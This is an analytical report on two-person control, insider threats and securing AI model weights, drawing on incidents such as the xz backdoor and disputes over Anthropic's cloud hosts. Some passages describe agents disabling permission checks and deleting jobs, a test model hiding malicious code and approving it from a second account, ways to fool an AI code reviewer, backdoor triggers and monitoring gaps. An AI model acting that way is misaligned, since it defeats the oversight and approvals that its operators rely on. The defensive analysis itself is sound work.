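According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleges that he tampered with a research project's code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance says the tampering didn't affect official projects or other business. This is one side's account, and no ruling on it seems to be public.

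ByteDance hasn't described what review the project had. If the account is right, requiring a second approver for shared training code would have had a good chance of stopping the intern, because somebody with a personal grievance usually has no accomplice. The approver would still have had to notice the harmful lines. Many companies would not have required a second approver, since this was research code, and an intern's experiments might well fall under an exemption like Google's.

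### The xz backdoor

On 29 March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, reported a backdoor in xz, a free compression tool included in most Linux systems. It would have let anyone with a particular private key run commands on many of the affected machines through their remote login service. Freund found it after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then the altered versions had mainly reached test editions of Linux.

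The backdoor came from an account called Jia Tan, which had contributed useful work to xz for more than two years. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, had pressed the overworked original maintainer to accept help, and Jia Tan became a co-maintainer who could publish releases alone.

The model's *p* makes little sense for such a group, because its second member was an attacker who had worked for years to join it. Under a two-person rule, the only safeguard would have been the original maintainer, who was tired and had good reason to trust his colleague.

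He would also have had trouble judging the change. The attacker hid most of the malicious code in binary test files, which a person can't read any more easily than model weights. The script that activated the code was in the release package but not in the public repository, so a reviewer checking the repository would not have seen it.

Requiring releases to come from an isolated build of the reviewed source would have exposed or blocked that mismatch. The attacker would then have had to put the script in the repository, where a second reviewer might have found it. Provenance and a second approver together would have reduced the risk more than either alone. Companies that let engineers package and upload model releases by hand have the same weakness.

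### Thefts outside the approval path

Prosecutors said Linwei Ding, then a software engineer at Google, took thousands of pages about the company's AI infrastructure, including hardware blueprints and details of the software it uses to train large language models, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The judge later threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that he was working for China's government. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that he was sentenced in September to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine.

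Google has strict two-person controls on production services and most code changes, but they don't cover reading design documents. A company could hardly require a second approver each time an engineer opened one. Google detected and reported Ding's theft, but only after he had taken the material. Giving fewer people access to each set of documents would probably have limited the damage more than requiring approvals. A second approver would have been much more useful if Ding had wanted a set of weights, because he would have needed one large file that few people had any reason to copy.

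In April 2026, a handful of people in a private chat group reportedly got access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased Anthropic model, on the day it was publicly announced (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group located the model by combining that person's credentials with details from a breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems.

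The group used the model, but the reports don't suggest that anyone copied its weights, so Anthropic's two-party control, which covers access to weights, didn't apply. A second approver for each evaluation session might have stopped the group, but evaluators may start many sessions a day, and an approver would soon stop reading the requests. Zero trust offers a better remedy, because tying the credentials to the contractor's managed laptop would have kept the rest of the group out even if they knew the model's location.

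Tom's Hardware reports that Mercor's breach followed an earlier one at LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to language models. A weakness at one supplier thus helped someone get past the controls of another company two steps away. The model of independent people in one company leaves out this kind of connection.

In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with spying on the company. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that he allegedly hid a recording device inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI has dismissed him, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). No control on a deployment pipeline would affect such a device, which could pick up research methods that a competitor can use without stealing weights.

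### Why the size of the benefit is still unknown

We can't tell from these incidents how often the rule works. Each became public because an attack at least partly succeeded, whereas a refused request is usually recorded only in a private log, if at all. An insider who gives up because they would need an accomplice leaves no trace. Published cases will therefore make two-person control look less effective than it is, though undetected thefts have the opposite effect.

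No trial has compared pipelines with and without the rule, and a convincing one would be very hard to run. If the true risks were 18.2% and 1.7% a year, a trial would need roughly 50 companies in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year. With *p* at 0.1%, it would need about 400 in each. Far fewer companies than that train frontier models, and the organisers would also have to find every successful attack, including those the companies missed.

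Companies could estimate *r* much more easily by planting faulty requests among the real ones, similar to the fake phishing emails many already send their staff. Estimating *p* is harder. A company can count the spies and stolen accounts it has found, but that gives only a minimum.

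## Who falls outside the rule: cloud staff, executives and AI agents

The 20 people in the probability model all worked for one company, and each needed a colleague's approval. Other people can often reach the same weights. Cloud companies own many of the machines that models run on, and their technicians don't go through the model developer's approval process. Executives may be able to have the rule switched off. AI agents now write much of the code that a second person is supposed to check.

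### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud hosts

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. His argument had four steps:

1. Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against most attackers, and its list of attackers included corporate espionage teams.
2. Amazon and Google offer Claude in many regions, so their data centres presumably hold its weights. Microsoft had just agreed to host Claude too.
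3. If a senior executive at one of these companies gave the order, its espionage team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for instance by altering access logs.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a running machine.

On this argument, weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Anthropic's two-party control would not stop thieves who broke in through a host, because they would never submit a request for access.

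In the probability model, the risk was 1.7% a year with 20 careful staff under a two-person rule and a 1% chance that any one of them is compromised. If three cloud hosts each have ten administrators who could reach the weights alone, the total risk rises to 27%. If each host enforces an equally careful two-person rule, the total is only 2.9%. The numbers of administrators are invented, but a developer clearly gains little from perfecting its own approvals while a host has none.

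Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends its Level 3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that a policy change of 14 May 2025 addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the same in public. He considered the attack out of scope because the change had excluded sophisticated insiders.

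### Basic and sophisticated insiders

Before that change, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, eight days before Anthropic activated the Level 3 protections. That left only basic insiders in scope, who have no access to systems that process model weights and so have the least opportunity to steal them. Two-party control still applies to the other insiders, but Anthropic does not promise that this control would stop them.

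The footnote left open whether somebody at another company can be an insider at all.

| Person | Under the May 2025 definitions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic recruiter with no access to the systems that process weights | Basic insider, in scope |
| Anthropic researcher who can request access to those systems | Sophisticated insider, out of scope |
| Cloud technician who can open the server but has no authority to use the weights | Disputed |
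| Cloud executive who could order the technician to do it | Disputed |

Habryka took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own people and had expected 50 to 100 of them to count as sophisticated. He estimated that there would be 2,000 to 3,000 sophisticated insiders if the term also covered people at partner companies. Karnofsky thought CISA's definition of an insider supported this broader reading, but he doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights.

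Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean a person with authorised access to the weights, and wasn't sure why the footnote referred to the systems instead. On his reading, the technician in the third row is not a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic has promised protection against them after all. His impression was that Anthropic did have that protection, though he said the judgement wasn't his to make and he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners.

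Whether a host's staff could take the weights is a separate question. One commenter cited Amazon's Nitro System, which is designed to give Amazon employees no means of reaching customer data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic had itself published a paper on what data centres would need to resist them. Nitro's restrictions are good evidence that an administrator at a keyboard couldn't reach the weights, but weaker evidence that the weights would be safe from a team that can take the machine apart. Confidential computing has the same weakness against physical attacks.

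The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that Microsoft had little motive to steal the weights, because getting caught would cost it far more than they were worth and its executives could go to prison. Habryka agreed that an attempt was unlikely. He guessed there was about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would try within a year, and cited Volkswagen's emissions fraud as proof that large firms sometimes take such risks. Anthropic's promise covered kinds of attacker, whatever their motives, so I think Habryka had the stronger argument about the wording. Karnofsky was mainly worried that terrorists, alone or in small groups, might use a stolen model, and he also seems right that in practice a cloud company's executives currently add little to that danger.

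Another commenter raised what may be a bigger problem, which is that criminals often break in by taking over an insider's account. If the standard excludes everyone with access to the weights, a gang that hacks one researcher's laptop gains the access that Anthropic has declined to make promises about, and two-party control is the main obstacle left.

### What Anthropic asks of its partners, and what it plans

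In May 2025, Anthropic said that partners hosting its models must have security controls equivalent to its own. The listed controls include multifactor login, code review by more than one party, integrity checks, audit logs, penetration tests, protection against the partner's own insiders, and approval of access to model deployments. The code review and access approval are forms of two-person control, or close to it. However, the list is a single table entry and gives no detail on how Anthropic checks that a partner complies.

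In August 2026, Anthropic's promise still excluded sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's 186-page report. Anthropic says no frontier developer currently meets the standard of protecting against them. It lists ten controls on its weights, including two-party approval, hourly repeat logins for privileged cloud accounts, limits on where in the cloud weights can be stored, and refusal of privileged operations from unapproved network locations. The company redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which, so outsiders cannot tell whether two-party approval has exceptions. Anthropic also expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security is uneven, which is close to Habryka's original point.

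In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic recommends that developers whose AI could automate research reach roughly RAND's SL4. It adds that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. Under such a regime, Anthropic would not need to guard against theft by Google's executives. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations alone.

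Anthropic's own plans are more modest. Its *Previous goals* (2026) shows that the company's February 2026 candidates for ambitious security research included continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles, a study of confidential computing for all model development, and a trial in which staff could use models only through an interface, with no access to the raw weights. All three would have constrained sophisticated insiders. By April the company had chosen two other projects: a small prototype of a highly secure research environment and a way to prove which weights produced a given output.

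By October, Anthropic had a working version of the second project, which checks live outputs against a specific set of weights (Anthropic, 2026). This would help catch a cloud employee who swapped in a different model, but not an employee who copied the real model. Anthropic also added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it is building its own. Owning the data centres removes the risk from the cloud company's staff, but Anthropic then has to vet the guards and technicians who replace them.

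The public has little more than informed guesses about the industry as a whole. In *Security*, a talk published on 30 May 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few advanced ones might have been starting on SL4, and some were much lower. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and talks to these companies, but she stressed that the estimate was her own and that none of it was public. The estimate is now 18 months old. SL3 is the first level that counts insiders as attackers, so her estimate implied that most companies were not yet well defended against their own staff, let alone the staff of a cloud host.

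People at suppliers that never hold the weights can also gain unauthorized access to models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a stored password for programs. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and closed the route within a day.

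### Who can change the policy software

An administrator who can edit the policy software can switch off the two-person rule. SLSA recommends that an administrator act with at least one other trusted person when erasing part of a project's history, but it relies on a record when an administrator switches off the review rule. If an administrator disables review for an afternoon, any change merged in that time breaks the rule's continuity, and the project can claim the protection again only from a later version onwards. Users can see the gap and decide whether to trust the code. A record of the gap comes much too late to protect model weights, which a thief can steal in less than an afternoon.

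According to rud.is, from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic ran traffic from the firms that supply human feedback without the filters that block questions about biological weapons. About 50,000 people had this access, and only their own employers had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have caught, which helps to explain why the gap lasted eleven months. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The filters did not control access to model weights, but an approval system built the same way could also fail without anyone noticing. A company can guard against this by logging every policy change in a separate system that the policy's administrators cannot alter.

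A chief executive can get around two-person control without an administrator account by telling two administrators, who both depend on the executive for their jobs, to make a change. The log would then show two approvals of what was really one person's decision. RAND's rule that a senior executive must help approve each full copy of the weights is sensible protection against a junior insider, but it doesn't protect against the executive.

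Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers across the industry restrict what all employees and contractors can do, "up to and including the company's CEO" and its most privileged engineers. Anthropic's own plan for that stage relies mostly on monitoring, with complete records of its important development work and AI systems that search them for suspicious behaviour. Monitoring might reveal an improper order from an executive, but whoever receives the alert must be willing to act on it.

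The chief executive already cannot change the written policy alone. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes together, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. A company could protect its approval software in a similar way. For example, it could adopt a 2-of-3 signing rule, give one key to a board member whom the CEO cannot dismiss, and require that member's signature for any change to the rules on weights. Board members are slow to reach, so the company would have to exempt routine settings.

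The other possibility is outside enforcement, since an executive can waive an internal rule more easily than a law. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) drew on seven systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They rate government-enforced standards highest for both security and likely compliance, and self-regulation lowest on both, though it costs companies the least. Government enforcement would involve inspections, government penetration tests and protection for whistleblowers. A whistleblower channel matters particularly here because the administrator who receives an improper order is probably the first to know about it.

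### Giving an AI agent its own identity

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software. The easiest way to deploy one is to let it borrow an engineer's login. It can then do everything the engineer can, and the log does not distinguish between them. Rose and colleagues left the identity of automated agents as an open issue in 2020, but their principles suggest how to handle one. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a failing evaluation script:

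1. The identity system creates a new identity for this agent and this task, and records which engineer started it.
2. The policy engine grants only permissions that the engineer holds and the task requires. The agent may read the evaluation code, propose a change and run tests. It may not read weights or approve anything.
3. The credential lasts 30 minutes. The agent can renew it until the task ends, and each renewal repeats the checks.
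4. If the agent starts a helper, the helper gets its own identity and some or all of the agent's permissions, but never more.
5. If the agent needs something else, such as a checkpoint, the request goes to people under the same two-person rule that would bind the engineer.

An incident at Anthropic shows what can happen without these limits. According to rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start helpers with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. The company believes the helper was trying to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because nobody was logging that employee's use of AI.

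The helper could have made the same mistake without causing harm if it had had its own identity and permission to delete only the jobs it had created. Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass. The company says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August, that it is building others to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

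Narrow permissions matter more for an agent than for an ordinary program because its behaviour depends on what it reads. A stranger can hide instructions in a web page or a bug report, and the agent may follow them. ekr (2026), a draft on AI security policy, states that nobody knows how to secure such systems completely and that any third-party input is potentially malicious. An agent that passes every identity check may therefore still be following an attacker's instructions.

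Companies can also monitor agents, but coverage is patchy. Anthropic uses Claude models to check its internal traffic. According to rud.is, these models check 25% of the important actions that common coding agents take and 0.2% of most other traffic in which a model uses tools. If each exchange has an independent 0.2% chance of selection, a session of 100 exchanges has an 18% chance of being checked at least once. A tester from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed.

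### Can an AI system be the second person?

Official definitions of two-person control require people, and SLSA's final wording reserves the term "trusted person" for humans. An organisation may exempt a trusted robot from review if no single person can influence its identity or code. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which updates a project's dependencies, and bots that move code between repositories. But the robot cannot give either of the two agreements that a change needs.

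A language model probably couldn't qualify as a trusted robot. Dependabot does one predictable job, but one person can influence a language model without touching its code, by writing text that it will read.

SLSA's rule also gives busy engineers a reason to hide an agent's part in writing code, which defeats the purpose of giving the agent its own identity. Two humans must review a change that an agent proposes under its own identity. If an engineer submits the same change under their own name, the engineer counts as one of the two, so only one colleague has to review it.

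This affects a great deal of code. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. In an October securities filing, Anthropic said Claude accounted for over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

The practical case for an AI reviewer is strong. People cannot carefully read everything that agents now write, and they were not very good at reviewing code before. In experiments by Braz and colleagues, when reviewers had not been told to think about security, only 21% noticed a missing check and 3% noticed a leaked password. A model can read every line of every change at any hour, with the same instructions each time. In 2025 Anthropic was already using Claude to "augment" its review of routine changes, especially changes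 to less sensitive files and small updates to changes that somebody had already approved. That wording describes help for a human reviewer and leaves open whether Claude's approval counted as the second approval.

The main objection is that an author and a reviewer built on the same model may make the same mistakes. In an invented example, a model's code contains 100 flaws, of which 60 are slips it would catch on a second look and 40 come from a gap in its knowledge. An unrelated reviewer who catches 80% of each kind leaves 20 flaws, while a copy of the author that catches 80% of the slips and none of the rest leaves 52. A copy with different instructions might do better, but extra copies would still miss the 40 that come from the gap. A model from another company would probably help, although models trained on similar data may share some gaps.

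Deliberate attacks are worse. An insider with access to the reviewing model can privately rewrite a harmful change until the model approves it. If each version had an independent 10% chance of passing, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of 20 versions passed. A human colleague would become suspicious long before the twentieth request. If someone has planted a backdoor in the model, a single hidden phrase could make every copy of the reviewer approve any change.

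The model itself might also be the attacker. In a February 2026 report on sabotage risk, Anthropic said that its staff used Claude Opus 4.6 heavily for coding and that it did not believe the model had dangerous goals of its own. But the company's current policy lists code review among the likely protections against sabotage by AI systems. If a model reviews code it wrote, that protection works only when the model is already trustworthy.

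A test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 showed that models can fake a second person. The institute removed the usual safeguards from several models and gave them internet access for a hacking exercise. In ten of 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real targets. In the most serious case described by rud.is, an agent picked the wrong target, hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, and approved the change from a second account it controlled. This would have satisfied a rule that counts accounts, but not one that requires a known human to touch a hardware key for each approval.

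For now, the safest arrangement is probably to let an AI reviewer block a change but never approve one. A human must still approve every change, so a manipulated or faulty model cannot let anything through by itself. However, the human may review less carefully, as reviewers tend to when they expect another check to catch serious problems. Hiding the model's result until the human has recorded a decision would reduce this risk but slow the review.

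## What the controls cost in speed, access and reliability

Human approvals take reviewers' time, and the stricter controls on weights take away access that some researchers use every day. The experts RAND consulted argued most about the size of the drawbacks and benefits of measures at its top two levels that they expected to hurt productivity, collaboration or company culture.

### How many people need the weights

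At SL2, a company can give its whole development team access to the weights, but SL3 limits access to 100 people. The experts disagreed about whether security requires reducing that number to the low tens.

Opponents of the deeper cut in access to the weights raised three objections. The cut would be unnecessary if other controls already stop a dishonest researcher, infeasible if too many jobs depend on the weights, and unjustified if the lost research is worth more than the added security. A company could check feasibility fairly easily by recording who uses the raw weights, and for what, over three months. The other two are harder to test because they depend on how likely a theft is and how much harm it would do.

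RAND thinks that better interfaces would ease much of the conflict between security and access, since most uses of a model don't require free access to the whole file. A researcher who only needs the model's answers loses nothing without the file. Debugging and interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, are harder to do through an interface.

### Why some researchers need more than an interface

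One fine-tuning interface that RAND suggests lets a researcher submit an input and get back the final layer's output. The researcher can then send back corrections to that output and learn how the input should change. But someone investigating why a model refuses a harmless question needs the activations, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next, and may also want to change one and see the effect. The usual tools for this load the whole model where the researcher can read it.

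The company can't safely add activations to the interface, because they can reveal the weights. Suppose part of a layer multiplies a vector of 10,000 numbers by a weight matrix *W* to produce another 10,000 numbers. A researcher can record 10,000 linearly independent input vectors as the columns of *X* and the matching outputs as the columns of *Y*. Since *Y* = *WX*, they can calculate all 100 million weights as *W* = *YX*⁻¹.

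Output limits would stop this but would also block ordinary work. If a model has 100 layers and each passes on 10,000 two-byte numbers, one token produces 2 MB of activations. RAND's suggested monthly quota of 1 GB would cover the activations for 500 tokens, or about 375 English words. At 400 KB an hour, exporting the activations for a single token would take five hours.

Researchers can avoid most of this by running their analysis next to the weights and taking out only the results. The same monthly quota would allow 5,000 charts of 200 KB each. However, RAND wants code that touches the weights to use as little outside software as possible, while researchers rely on outside libraries that change often. Sensitive actions at SL3 must also wait for a security review, which RAND says may cause a significant delay. Such a delay is tolerable for a planned experiment but much worse for debugging,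 where each result determines what to try next.

Researchers could develop their methods on small or public models and use the restricted weights only for final tests. This would work less well for finding backdoors, which can be much weaker in a small model than in a large one. A company that made its weights very hard to study might therefore reduce theft but miss more tampering.

### Google's experience with a deployment check

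Google calls BAB, its check on programs entering production, a strong control for mature products, but says it might slow the early development of new systems and experiments that involve no sensitive data, such as finding better ways to encode data that is already public. Some of this work therefore always runs without BAB.

The exemption also makes it harder to keep every machine busy, because these programs run on separate machines. To move a machine from one group to another, staff must clear its work, restart it and put it through Google's most thorough cleaning process. Programs that handle untrusted data also need a sandbox, which can reduce efficiency by a double-digit percentage. Google gives no figure for the engineering time that BAB itself requires.

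A frontier developer would get less relief from such an exemption, because many of its experiments use the weights of its best models.

BAB also saves some labour. Google used to check by hand that its financial reporting systems complied with US accounting law, and BAB automated many of those checks.

According to Lees and Chuvakin, Google first ran the check in monitoring mode, which recorded violations without blocking anything. This avoided disruption, but the operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. New projects now usually begin enforcement after only a short trial to confirm that the rules are right.

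Before making BAB compulsory, Google found a handful of service owners who would benefit immediately and asked them to volunteer. It then appointed a team to manage the change and found someone in each product group to take responsibility for it. Most of Google's teams already reviewed code and shared the same repository, build system and deployment system, which made the change easier. A research lab where every team has its own scripts would probably find it harder.

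### Approval by a board or by a colleague

Many large companies send significant software changes to a change advisory board, a committee outside the team that wrote them. The best-known evidence on this practice comes from *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, a report by DORA, a Google Cloud research group that studies software delivery.

Almost 1,000 people answered DORA's survey about their teams' practices and results. DORA recruited them through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. It grouped them by four measures: how often they released software, how long a finished change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of changes caused a failure. The best group released several times a day, and at most 15% of its changes failed. The worst group released between once a month and once every six months, and 46–60%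 of its changes failed.

In DORA's 2019 survey, respondents whose organisations required approval from an outside board or senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be in the worst-performing group. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failures. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process, whatever it was, were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best-performing group. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a similar result from the 2018 book *Accelerate*, although two of the book's three authors also worked on the 2019 survey.

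DORA recommends peer review instead, in which a teammate approves each change during development. This still prevents anyone from approving their own work. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that board members far removed from a change might not understand its implications. Its findings therefore support choosing a second person who knows the work, as the official definition of two-person control also requires.

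The survey can't show that boards cause poor performance, because it only measured which practices and results occurred together. Teams may set up a board because they have frequent failures, and DORA says organisations often respond to problems by adding approvals. Old, tangled software could also cause both the failures and the decision to set up a board. DORA allowed for company size and industry, but it couldn't rule out every other explanation. Two of DORA's four performance measures are also about speed, so a board that only delayed releases would push a team towards the worst-performing group without causing any failures.

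In DORA's survey, a change is a "failure" if it degrades the service. An engineer could steal a checkpoint without degrading the service, so the results are little evidence of whether a board would stop an insider.

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, studied records of more than one million production changes that a sample of firms made in 2019 for its report *Implementing Technology Change* (2021). The firms' change review boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and some boards rejected none all year. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems, which fits DORA's findings.

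A board that rejects nothing may still be useful if teams fix weak proposals before submitting them. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes, but they were more complex. The FCA also describes both peer review and manual testing as prone to human error.

AI tools have made the review workload harder to manage. Google Cloud (2025), reporting on DORA's 2025 survey, says that more changes lead to instability unless a company has robust controls such as automated tests. 7ynk3r (2026), in *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, adds that DORA blames part of the strain on approval systems built for less code. If each engineer on a team submits three changes a day and a review takes 20 minutes, each engineer spends an hour a day reviewing on average. If AI triples the number of changes, they must spend three hours or read less carefully.

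DORA advises against putting every change through the same process. A company could rely on automated tests for a change to a button's colour and reserve human review for changes to prompts, training data and the hash of the production model.

### Repairing an outage at night

Security controls have delayed the repair of major outages. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had an outage of about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November 2025. A second, on 5 December, affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare acknowledged in *Code Orange* (2025) that both times its security systems kept staff from reaching the tools they needed.

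Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own zero trust products, so a network failure could also block access to the tools needed to fix it. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and it covered few tools. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built backup authorization routes for 18 important services and held a drill with more than 200 staff. Cloudflare doesn't blame a two-person rule for the delays, but an approval service that depended on the failed network would have caused the same problem.

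Every backup route also gives an attacker another way in, especially if staff use it often. In the FCA's sample, emergency changes made up 3–5% of the total, but almost 20% at some firms. The average firm made 35,000 changes a year. At that volume, 3% is about three emergency changes a day, which a security team could investigate individually. At 20%, there would be 19 a day, and a malicious one would be much easier to miss. DORA recommends making the normal process fast enough to use in an emergency.

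RAND accepts longer outages at its higher security levels. The 24-hour wait at SL4 applies to any change to the code that controls access to the weights, including an urgent repair. At SL5, RAND would bar engineers from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical failure. It also rules out any backup method for recovering a lost encryption key, so a mistake with the key could make a copy of the weights unusable.

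For a small company, the main difficulty is finding enough people. Suppose six engineers share the night shifts, and each has a 95% chance of answering an alert within 15 minutes, independently of the others:

| Night cover | Nights on call per person each year | Chance that enough people answer |
|---|---|---|
| One person, who can act alone | 61 | 95% |
| Two people, both needed | 122 | 90% |
| Three people, any two needed | 183 | 99% |

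With two people on call, each engineer works twice as many nights, and the chance of a late start on repairs rises from one in 20 to one in ten. Adding a third person nearly eliminates the risk of a late start, but then each engineer is on call every other night. Twenty engineers could keep two people on call by working 37 nights each a year, though a larger group is more likely to contain two bad actors. If only two people are on call, the software can't choose an approver at random.

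The company could reduce the burden by letting one engineer take actions that are easy to undo, such as restarting the service or returning to one of the last two approved releases. Installing a new release or reading secret weights would still take two people. An attacker with one stolen account could then cause a nuisance, but couldn't install a new model or take the weights. Returning to a recent release only helps if that release works, so the team should test the process during the day.

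### What to adopt first

The four views suggest different starting points for a small company running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and for a frontier developer:

| View | Small company | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Existing controls suffice | Hardware login keys and fixed software versions | A list of every dataset and checkpoint, with encryption for the weights |
| Nobody should act alone | A second reviewer for code, prompts and the model's hash | Two approvers for access to weights, with no way around them |
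| Weights and data need proof of origin | A check of the publisher's signature before loading the model | Signed provenance from the training service |
| Approvals are too weak against states | Little for the public weights | Interfaces that resist copying, output limits and fewer people with access |

A small company that uses unmodified public weights can skip the most expensive controls, though it still has to prevent tampering and protect its customers' data. RAND advises small and mid-sized organisations to rely on large, trusted security platforms, because security tools they build themselves are more likely to add flaws than remove them.

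Such a company should probably start with hardware login keys, then record the model's hash and have the serving program reject any file that doesn't match. The next step is to require a second reviewer for changes to that hash, the code and the prompts. A few engineers can do all of this. SL2 also calls for qualified people to be available around the clock to respond to a breach, but they can work for an outside firm.

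A frontier developer should first find every copy of its weights and move them to a few controlled systems. RAND calls this a prerequisite for many other controls, and a two-person rule on one copy does little good if another is on an unguarded server. The developer can then require two approvers for access and begin moving researchers to restricted interfaces, starting with those who only need the model's answers. Interpretability researchers should move last, once the developer has tools that work inside the secure environment.

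RAND generally recommends getting one security level working well before paying for the next. But a developer that needs to move up several levels within a few years may have to start the slowest work, such as redesigning data centres, while it is still fixing its approval process.

A small company with secret weights is in the hardest position. For SL3, RAND suggests a security team of at least 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger, so a company of 40 would need more than half its staff to work on security. It could realistically keep very few copies of the weights, limit access to a few people and rent secure hosting from a larger company, but then it would also have to trust the host's staff.
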